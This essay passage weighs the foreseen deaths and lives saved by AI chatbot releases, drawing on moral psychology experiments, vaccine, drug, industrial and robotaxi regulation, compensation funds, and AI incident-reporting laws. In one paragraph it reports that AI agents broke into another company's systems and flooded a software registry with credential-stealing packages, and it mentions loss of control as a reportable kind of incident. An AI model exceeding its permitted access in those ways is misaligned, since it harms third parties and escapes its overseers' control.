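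A developer should therefore require stronger evidence for more intrusive steps. A chatbot can ask about safety after an ambiguous remark, but it should see clearer signs of danger before telling a contact the user chose in advance, and evidence of a specific and immediate danger before calling the emergency services.

A user's privacy has less weight when the user threatens somebody else. A woman whose former partner tells a chatbot how he plans to find her has not agreed to keep his conversations secret, and a warning may be her best chance to escape. False alarms still matter just as much, because some people who describe such plans are writing crime novels.

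## Experiments on how people judge foreseen deaths

Many moral arguments about foreseen harm rely on intuitions, mostly those of philosophers, about invented cases such as Transplant or the choice between Ruth and the city. Psychologists have put similar cases to large numbers of other people, and have also studied how the public reacts to companies and machines that cause deaths.

### The chairman who didn't care

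In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is almost identical, but the programme helps the environment.

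The chairman is equally indifferent to the environment in both stories, and affecting it is never his goal. Yet 82% of those who read the first story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

In Knobe's second experiment, participants read about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing that some of the soldiers will die and saying that he cares only about taking the hill. 77% of them said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In a version where the same order also rescues the squad, 30% said he intentionally took the soldiers out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

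The second experiment had only 42 participants, so its percentages could easily be off by nearly 20 points. The chairman result is much better supported. Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, gave the chairman stories to nearly 8,000 people and found a similar gap.

Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. Feltz's review *The Knobe Effect* sorts the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. Adams and Steadman accepted Knobe's findings about ordinary language but suspected that people call the harm intentional mainly to show that they blame the chairman.

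The lieutenant resembles a developer in that he knows some people will die but not which ones. If Adams and Steadman are right, a survey in which most people said that a company intentionally killed its users would show that they blamed the company, but would reveal little about its plans. The lieutenant result is also limited, because Knobe asked whether the lieutenant intentionally exposed the soldiers to danger, not whether he intentionally killed them.

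Both of Knobe's agents also say they don't care. People would presumably judge a developer that had paid for good safeguards less harshly, but these two experiments can't show how much less. Neither harmful story includes a benefit comparable to the 1,000 people saved in version A of the invented example. If the gap between blame and praise carried over, a company that released version A purely for profit would get a lot of blame for the 100 deaths and hardly any credit for the lives saved.

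### Trolleys in 42 countries

Double effect treats harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. The largest test of whether people make this distinction is reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), which used Moral Machine, a popular website about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, 70,000 visitors to the site also answered three older dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person.

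| Case | How the one person dies | Is the death a means of saving the five? | Share who would act (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley, diverted to another track, hits a worker | No | 81% |
| Loop | The diverted trolley hits a worker, whose body stops it before it reaches the five | Arguably | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes a large man off a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | Yes | 51% |

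People in every country accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge. This fits double effect, but the 30-point gap exaggerates the support for it, because Footbridge also involves physically pushing a man off a bridge. Loop involves no pushing, and its acceptance rate is only nine points below Switch's. The remaining 21-point gap between Loop and Footbridge could reflect the pushing, the fact that the death is more clearly a means in Footbridge, or both.

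If much of people's reluctance to push the man in Footbridge comes from the physical contact, they may object less than Quinn would to a company that profits from lonely users' dependence, because no employee touches the users.

The sample was far from representative. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. Smaller studies provide some checks. Many Labs 2 found that people significantly preferred acting in Switch to acting in Loop in 11 of 19 countries, with results in the same direction in most of the others. *Small-scale utilitarianism* tested trolley problems in a farming population in Nicaragua and found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five there too.

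The order of the cases was the same everywhere, but overall willingness to act was higher in the United States than in China or Japan, and higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Earlier research had found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy. Awad and colleagues suggest that this may make people less willing to endorse it where friends are hard to replace, because losing a friend's trust matters more there. The evidence is only a correlation across 23 countries, but it raises the possibility that concern for reputation explains some of the disagreement.

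A release resembles Switch in that the deaths don't help save anyone. But a developer has revenue at stake and months to improve its safeguards, while the person at the switch earns nothing from the decision and has no time to look for a safer option, so four out of five people would not necessarily approve of version A.

### Do people really favour identified victims?

Steuwer distinguished a victim who is already fixed but unknown, as in the dust cloud case, from one whom chance has yet to pick. Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested almost exactly this difference in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. In their game, some participants lost their money, and those who kept theirs could give them part of it. People gave more when the victim had already been drawn than when the draw was about to happen, even though they learned nothing personal about the victim in either case. In a second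 test, donors gave more towards a house for a needy family when told that the charity had already selected the family, without being told which one, than when told that it would select one later.

In a better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey and then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who saw a photograph and description of one little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

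Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because people gave less to the girl.

Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, and almost no effect in the three largest samples. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and estimated a correlation of 0.002. In 2023 they reported their own version of the Save the Children experiment, with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. They found no effect, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists theirs as a failed replication.

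*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* repeated a classic experiment about sick children, using 1,835 American participants. It also found that identifying a child did not make people willing to donate more, although they felt more emotion. In July 2026, UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reported that the effect on donations had also failed to replicate in field experiments.

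Most of the replications with published details tested pictures and personal descriptions, so they provide less evidence about Small and Loewenstein's finding on victims who are already determined. Giving away a few dollars is also very different from reacting to a lawsuit. The charity experiments are no longer a good reason to be sure that the public reacts more strongly to a named teenager than to a table of expected deaths, though that may well be true.

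The failed replications also make it harder to dismiss sympathy for Ruth as a well-documented bias. If the bias is tiny or absent, someone who would let her die to spare the unknown resident needs to explain why her concentrated risk doesn't matter.

### Companies that put a price on lives

People's reactions to corporate risk calculations matter more directly to a developer, because jurors can punish a company for making them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet. According to Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis*, the jury made the award partly because the company had compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of a safer design. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

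Viscusi suspected that jurors were punishing companies simply for doing a cost-benefit analysis. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults an account of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had weighed the costs of a safety improvement against its benefits. Participants awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had done an analysis, though ideally a sound analysis showing that the improvement cost more than it was worth would have helped the company.

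Jurors imposed larger penalties on companies that used a higher value for a life in their calculations. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point when they set the penalty. A manufacturer that used a regulator's figure, and so would have adopted more safety measures, could expect a larger penalty than one that used a lower figure.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considered the finding unsurprising given the outcry over the Ford Pinto. Ford had decided, based on such an analysis, not to make an $11 safety change to each car.

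The jurors' reaction is partly justified, because a company that has calculated how many people will die can't claim that it didn't know, and foresight matters to blame. The company's analysis may also be flawed. In another case Viscusi describes, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, and the family's lawyers said that Chrysler had known about the latch. Chrysler estimated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle, or $600,000 for a million vans. At the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation now values a life, the change would have been worthwhile if it had even a 5% chance of preventing one death. Chrysler maintained that the latch posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later overturned.

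But Viscusi's mock jurors also punished companies whose analyses were sound, which gives companies a reason not to analyze risks. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames the courts' hostility to such analyses for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches. He proposes that companies place a higher value on lives and in return receive legal protection for their analyses. That protection would need limits, since an analysis can also show that a company knew of a cheap repair and refused to make it.

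A chatbot developer faces this problem whenever it compares safeguards. A document showing that a safeguard would prevent 50 deaths but also prevent 100 rescues might be the best evidence that the developer was right to reject that safeguard. A jury considering the death of a child among the 50 could see the same document as a decision to let that child die.

In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges had fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than jury-eligible adults and were less inclined to demand zero risk. The jury-eligible group made its worst errors about unlikely events with very large losses, which describes a chatbot's risk to an individual user fairly well.

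Viscusi and Reid Hastie also argued that juries manage risk badly because an accident seems more predictable after it has happened. Lempert argues in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that their research fails to make the case for reform. Viscusi's experiment on corporate analyses is also limited because people filling in a survey don't argue with eleven others or hear weeks of evidence.

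### How safe a machine has to be

People may judge a death more harshly when a machine is involved. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants in total, on how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would ride in it.

In the first experiment, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel chose the minimum share of the average human's accidents that a driver would have to avoid before they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving taxi and half about a human taxi driver. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human driver. At high levels of safety, such as 75% or 90% fewer accidents, people were more willing to ride with the human than with an equally safe machine.

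Part of the reason may be that people overrate their own driving. The typical participant thought 66% of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving highest wanted the car to be safer. A second study, with 896 people and a different scale, had similar results.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly believe they drive better than average. These participants then rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly. People in the earlier studies, who were not told this, had already held machines to a higher standard, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

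*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) reports a similarly demanding figure from Peng Liu and colleagues, who found that the public wants self-driving cars to cut road deaths by three quarters. Waiting for that could lead to more deaths overall. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the research organisation RAND that introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than people, instead of waiting for near-perfect safety, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years.

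Percentages of this kind are hard to apply to a chatbot because they depend on which deaths one counts. Version A affects whether each of 1,100 people a year lives or dies. Of these, 1,000 would die without the release and 100 would die with it, a 90% reduction. But if all these deaths are suicides, about 90,000 of the billion users would die by suicide in an ordinary year, and the release lowers that number by only 1%. Someone who required a 75% reduction would approve of version A if they counted only deaths among the 1,100, but reject it if they counted suicides among all users.

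Shariff and colleagues also discuss betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something that was supposed to protect people. In experiments by Koehler and Gershoff, participants awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the vaccine they preferred would leave 200 unprotected, while the other would leave 100 unprotected and harm one.

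If people react to chatbots the same way, a company that presents its product as a caring listener can expect more anger over a death than one that sells a search tool. Users might also prefer a system that rescues fewer people if it never makes anyone worse.

These answers concern hypothetical rides and vaccines, and Shariff and colleagues warn that actual behaviour could differ substantially. They cite anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed once in a self-driving car, and then perhaps trusted it too much.

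### From public opinion to moral argument

Alfred Mele had held that it is always wrong to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew this view after reading an early version of Knobe's paper. Knobe writes, however, that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". Even if nearly everyone says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they could be wrong. Defenders of a doctrine in which "intended" means part of the agent's plan can keep that meaning, as long as they don't rely on the public's different use of the word to argue that a company killed people intentionally.

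Whether a reaction counts as a bias often depends on one's moral theory. A consequentialist will call it a mistake to choose the vaccine that leaves 100 more people unprotected. Someone who agrees with Lange that a company can take on a duty to users who rely on it may think betrayal is a wrong in itself, which people are right to resent. The experiment can't show who is right, because both would expect people to make the same choice.

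Inconsistency is easier to demonstrate than error, but it doesn't show which judgement to change. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so their result could not show whether people gave too much to the girl or too little to everyone else. Teaching donors about the inconsistency made them more consistent but less generous, which doesn't seem like moral progress.

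Findings about where an intuition comes from can still weaken an argument that depends on it. If people reject the push in Footbridge largely because it involves physical contact, their reluctance is poor evidence that using someone as a means is especially wrong. Defenders of double effect would then have to rely on arguments such as Quinn's that nobody is simply available for other people's purposes. This gives consequentialists little advantage, since their intuition that five deaths are worse than one also has a psychological explanation.

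In an experiment closer to a real release, researchers could tell people that a chatbot saves 1,000 lives a year and contributes to 100 deaths, and then vary one fact at a time, such as whether the company wanted the long conversations that led to the deaths or whether it had paid for a safeguard. The answers would help predict which releases the public will tolerate.

Such predictions have some moral weight even if the public is mistaken. If anger over a few early deaths leads people to abandon a system that would have saved many more lives, that loss is one of the consequences of releasing it too soon. A developer that kept quiet about the deaths it expects, to avoid the anger, would be deceiving the people who bear the risk.

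## How vaccines, medicines, vehicles and AI laws handle expected deaths

Governments already let companies sell products that will predictably kill a few people and save many more, and they usually do so openly. The conditions they set depend a good deal on whether the people at risk are also the ones who benefit.

### Vaccines

Regulators are especially strict about vaccines because most people who get one are healthy. Before selling a new vaccine, a manufacturer has to test it in stages, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with thousands. Even the large trials miss rare harms. A trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000.

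In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to rule out chance. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases among vaccinated children. Health officials suspended the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the added risk of obstruction at about 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

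Withdrawing RotaShield made sense in the United States, where rotavirus killed a few dozen children a year. In poorer countries the virus killed hundreds of thousands, so the vaccine might have saved far more children than it harmed. Whether a chatbot's medical advice does more good than harm likewise depends partly on whether its users could see a doctor instead.

Once a vaccine is in use, US officials monitor it in two ways. Anyone can report a suspected injury, which helps officials spot possible problems quickly but can't show that the vaccine caused them. Researchers then test for a link by comparing the medical records of vaccinated and similar unvaccinated people. Many suspected harms from chatbots appear in lawsuits and news reports, but hardly anyone has the records needed to test whether the chatbots caused them.

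A vaccine worth approving will still injure some people. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market, Congress created a no-fault compensation programme. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows otherwise. The 1986 law set the payment for a death at $250,000.

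Manufacturers got legal protection in return. Families must apply to the programme before they can sue, and since a 2011 Supreme Court ruling they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. AI developers might like a similar arrangement, but the one for vaccine makers is part of a system that also requires trials, official approval and monitoring.

### Medicines that nobody can make completely safe

Many medicines are dangerous even when the manufacturer has done everything right. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1965, calls such products "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes did serious damage but was worth taking because rabies almost always kills. A seller that prepares such a product properly and gives an adequate warning is not strictly liable, so an injured patient has to show that the seller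 was at fault. California courts apply this rule to all prescription drugs, while courts in many other states decide drug by drug.

The rule excuses only dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove. A chatbot developer could use similar reasoning to defend an occasional error that no known method prevents, but not to defend leaving out the precise safeguard from the consequentialist example, which would have saved 30 more lives a year.

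The later *Restatement*, from 1998, treats a drug's design as defective only if well-informed doctors would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Version B of the invented example would easily pass this test, because 999 million people benefit from it. But the test relies on doctors to keep a drug away from the patients it would harm. No one prescribes a chatbot, so the million vulnerable users can open the app themselves.

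Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, is closer to version C, because the patients at risk are the ones it may save. Nearly 1 in 100 patients taking it develops a severe shortage of white blood cells, and roughly 1 in 8,000 dies of it. Several countries withdrew the drug in the 1970s after deaths in Finland. The FDA approved it in 1989 for patients whom other drugs had failed, provided they had regular blood tests. In 2002 the FDA also approved it for reducing suicidal behaviour. In 2025 the agency stopped requiring pharmacies to check the test results before supplying the drug, partly because the paperwork kept patients from getting it.

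The FDA accepts a 1 in 8,000 risk of death from clozapine because the patients who take that risk could also benefit greatly. No regulator would accept the same risk from a routine childhood vaccine. The FDA also relaxed a safeguard for clozapine once it judged that the safeguard was no longer worth the burden, and a chatbot developer might one day have good reason to do the same.

Warnings are a less expensive safeguard, but they can have unintended effects. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants and similar drugs in more than 4,400 young people. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, though none died by suicide. The FDA required the drugs to carry its most prominent type of warning. Prescriptions to young people then fell, and researchers still disagree about whether the drop led to more suicide attempts.

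### Industrial risk in Britain

A patient may accept a dangerous drug for their own sake, but someone who lives beside a chemical plant mostly bears its risk for other people's benefit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, limits how much of this risk anyone should bear.

HSE regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Benefits can justify a higher risk only in exceptional cases. HSE treats risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The risk from electricity is near this lower level. HSE points out that electricity kills several people every year but saves many more by heating homes and powering life support machines.

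Between the two levels, a company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a phrase the Court of Appeal explained in a 1949 coal mine case. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, a company would not have to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but it would have to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

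The British rule is more demanding than an ordinary cost-benefit test. It would almost certainly require the developer to adopt the safeguard discussed under Walzer's requirement, even though that safeguard failed a cost-benefit test at $20 million per death prevented.

HSE has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, mentioned a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit. The guidance also let inspectors demand more where hospitals or many children or elderly people were nearby.

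The British levels separate version A from version B in the invented example. Version A adds a risk of 1 in 10 million for each user, well inside the broadly acceptable range, while version B adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of the million vulnerable users, which is at the limit.

HSE does not rely on average risks alone. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of dying from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level that usually calls for action. But HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and endangered their tenants, many of them young.

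The vulnerable users in version C also face a 1 in 10,000 risk from the system, but their overall risk falls. Clozapine is a better comparison for them than industrial limits, which would fit poorly because these users are not bearing the risk for somebody else's benefit.

Even full compliance will not prevent every death. HSE tells its staff to expect harm sometimes even after a company has done all it reasonably can, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people".

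### Self-driving cars and the balance of risks

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a group of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car industry executives and others to write ethical rules for automated driving. In its report, Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving (2017), the group held that the state may license these cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, the group held, risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

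The commission thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally, not just the total number of casualties. It compared this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. But it rejected sacrificing one person to save several others, and held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in them.

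Version A passes this test for its users, and version B fails because it makes a million people less safe. Read literally, the demand for an equal reduction would also rule out version C, because vulnerable users gain far more than everyone else. It would be strange to forbid version C for that reason, and the commission's comparison with vaccination suggests that each person must benefit, but not necessarily equally.

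The commission did not think a positive balance makes every death acceptable. If an airbag kills someone by inflating when it shouldn't, the death is still a wrong, though the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected. Manufacturers must also monitor the systems they have sold and improve them where possible. According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the report paved the way for a 2021 German law on autonomous driving.

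How much safer than people should the cars be before anyone can buy one? Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled 500 possible futures to compare early release with waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First sales to the public | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
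| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release does better mainly because it starts 20 years sooner. The cars also improve as they drive more miles, so in this scenario they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND found no future in the full set in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run, though in some the totals were similar.

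Those results assume that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that they keep improving. These assumptions may not hold for chatbots. No developer has shown that its chatbot prevents more deaths than it contributes to, and in Nepal and colleagues' tests, the newer chatbots stopped suggesting help sooner. Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles, but RAND says this did not influence the work.

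Deployment has not followed either scenario. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, runs its own fleet in selected cities instead of selling slightly safer cars to everyone. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes causing injury (82% fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (95% fewer). The latter figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

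This is far better than the 10% improvement at the start of RAND's early scenario. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The distance driven is also too short to show much about deaths alone. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of withholding video of the dragging, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. Kalra had warned that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, but Waymo continued to expand.

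Small fleets of self-driving cars gave companies the experience that RAND thought early release would provide, while exposing far fewer people to the first mistakes. Chatbot developers mostly released their products widely from the start. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its launch.

### Compensation when nobody did wrong

The vaccine programme pays families even when approving and giving the vaccine was the right decision. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, offers a contractualist argument for doing this more widely. Cai argues that society may permit activities that impose risks on people only if it compensates those who are eventually harmed, and that everyone who benefits from an activity should share the cost.

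Endörfer agrees with the conclusion but thinks Cai cannot reach it by judging principles by people's prospects. In his version of the air travel case, each person under a flight path has a 1 in a million chance of an injury that would take $500,000 to put right. An airline could promise $500,000 to anyone it injures, or it could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Both offers are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so judged by prospects, nobody has a reason to reject the second. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, the farmer who lost his arm, that he had already received his 50 cents.

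A chatbot developer could make the same argument. A 1 in 10 million risk of death is valued at about $1.42, using the US value of a statistical life, and a free chatbot is worth more than that to most users. The developer could therefore claim that it compensated every user, including the 100 who died, in advance.

Cai argues that a guarantee of compensation would also relieve people's fear of being harmed and left with nothing. Endörfer replies that such a small risk should cause little fear, and that the airline could offset it by slightly raising the advance payment. He adds that someone with a normal dislike of risk would give up the guarantee for a large enough sum, such as $10,000.

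This reply proves less than it seems to. In Endörfer's example, 10 million people live under the flight paths. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $100 billion, while paying the ten people expected to be injured would cost $5 million. The same $500,000 is also worth more to a farmer who has just lost an arm than to a million people who each receive 50 cents. Endörfer answers that contractualists cannot add up the cost to all the contributors, but a society choosing between the two schemes has no good reason to ignore that total.

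He also considers whether a general duty to help people in need could replace compensation. If that duty required restoring Jeb's position, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of being less restrictive. If it required only a trip to hospital, Jeb would still be much worse off than he needed to be.

A fund for chatbot deaths would pay the victims' families. For version A, paying $250,000 for each of 100 deaths a year would cost $25 million, or only 2.5 cents per user. But a flat charge per user would give careless companies no reason to improve, so it would be better to charge more to those with worse safety records.

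It would be hard to decide which families qualify. The vaccine programme can use a list of injuries because some of them typically follow a particular vaccine within hours or days. A suicide has no similar sign that a chatbot contributed to it. By Altman's estimate, about 78,000 ChatGPT users die by suicide each year. Paying each family $250,000 would cost nearly $20 billion a year, even if ChatGPT had contributed to very few of the deaths. A fund could instead presume that the chatbot contributed when the transcript shows that it encouraged the death or broke the company's rules for a crisis. Families would then need a right to see the transcript.

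### What AI laws count

Somebody has to notice a death before anyone can compensate the family or correct the fault. The main AI laws differ greatly in whether they require developers to report such deaths.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Because one death is enough, 100 deaths across 100 conversations could count as 100 incidents.

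In practice, many would go unreported. A developer usually doesn't learn that a user has died unless the family contacts it or sues, and even then it may deny that the chatbot played a part. The definition is also awkward to apply, because its drafters wrote it for complete AI systems rather than the models inside them. Companies may read it narrowly. In 2026 OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials.

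California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A single death can be reportable if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control, but a chatbot's harmful reply to a suicidal user would not normally count as a loss of control.

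New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments largely copied California's definition, including its threshold of more than 50. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Event | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| One suicide that a chatbot encouraged | Yes, if the developer knows of the death and accepts the link | No |
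| 100 such suicides over a year | Yes, as separate incidents | No |
| A faulty update that contributes to 60 suicides in a week | Yes | Probably not, since it is not a listed kind of incident |
| A model's own cyberattack on hospitals that kills 60 patients | Yes | Yes |

HSE has a rule for disasters in addition to its limits on each person's risk. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a threshold for disasters but no limit on each person's risk, so a chatbot could contribute to thousands of separate deaths without reaching the threshold.

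The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that California require reports of deaths to which a model materially contributes, if they fall within the catastrophic categories or occur through automated AI research. The law would still not cover most suicides that follow ordinary conversations. A different California law, on companion chatbots, comes closer to covering them. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be a poor measure of safety, since all 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested already recommend outside help at first.

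Even the EU's reports would cover only harms. An official who received all 100 reports about version A would not learn from them that it had saved 1,000 people, and so could not tell whether the balance of risks was positive.

### How far a chatbot resembles a medicine or a car

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, based on trials that test that use, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has no single use to approve. A company would normally need the FDA's permission to market a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but it can offer a general-purpose chatbot to millions of depressed people without that permission. Regulators could narrow this gap by looking at how people use chatbots and, for instance, requiring separate evidence on medical questions and on conversations with people in crisis, since developers know that both are common.

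A chatbot also has no dose, and time spent is a rough substitute. Time is a useful measure where safeguards weaken in long conversations. But ten hours of help with a spreadsheet carries much less risk than ten hours of talk about dying, so a limit on hours alone would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second.

Drug makers test a product that then stays the same, and they need permission for important changes. Developers may update a chatbot many times a year, so by the end of a three-year trial, nobody would be using the version tested. A realistic trial also couldn't detect the harm in version A, because researchers would need about 30 million people to have a 95% chance of seeing one death from a 1 in 10 million risk. A trial limited to vulnerable users could be a thousand times smaller, which is a good reason to test how new versions reply to these users and then release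 them in stages.

A chatbot company can find a problem in its own records and change the product for everyone within days, whereas withdrawing the RotaShield vaccine could not undo the doses infants had already received. The company therefore needs less certainty before a release than a vaccine maker does, provided that it looks for problems and its corrections work.

Some Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company said it had installed corrected software throughout its fleet by 17 November 2025. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the US road safety regulator began investigating a year later whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall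 filing mentioned no collisions.

The software of a closely watched fleet of about 2,900 cars has apparently kept making a mistake that is easy to see from the street, so a chatbot company's announcement that it has fixed its replies to suicidal users needs checking too. The road safety regulator can investigate whether a recall worked, but SB 53 doesn't give the California office that receives AI incident reports the power to demand a technical investigation, or even a second report.
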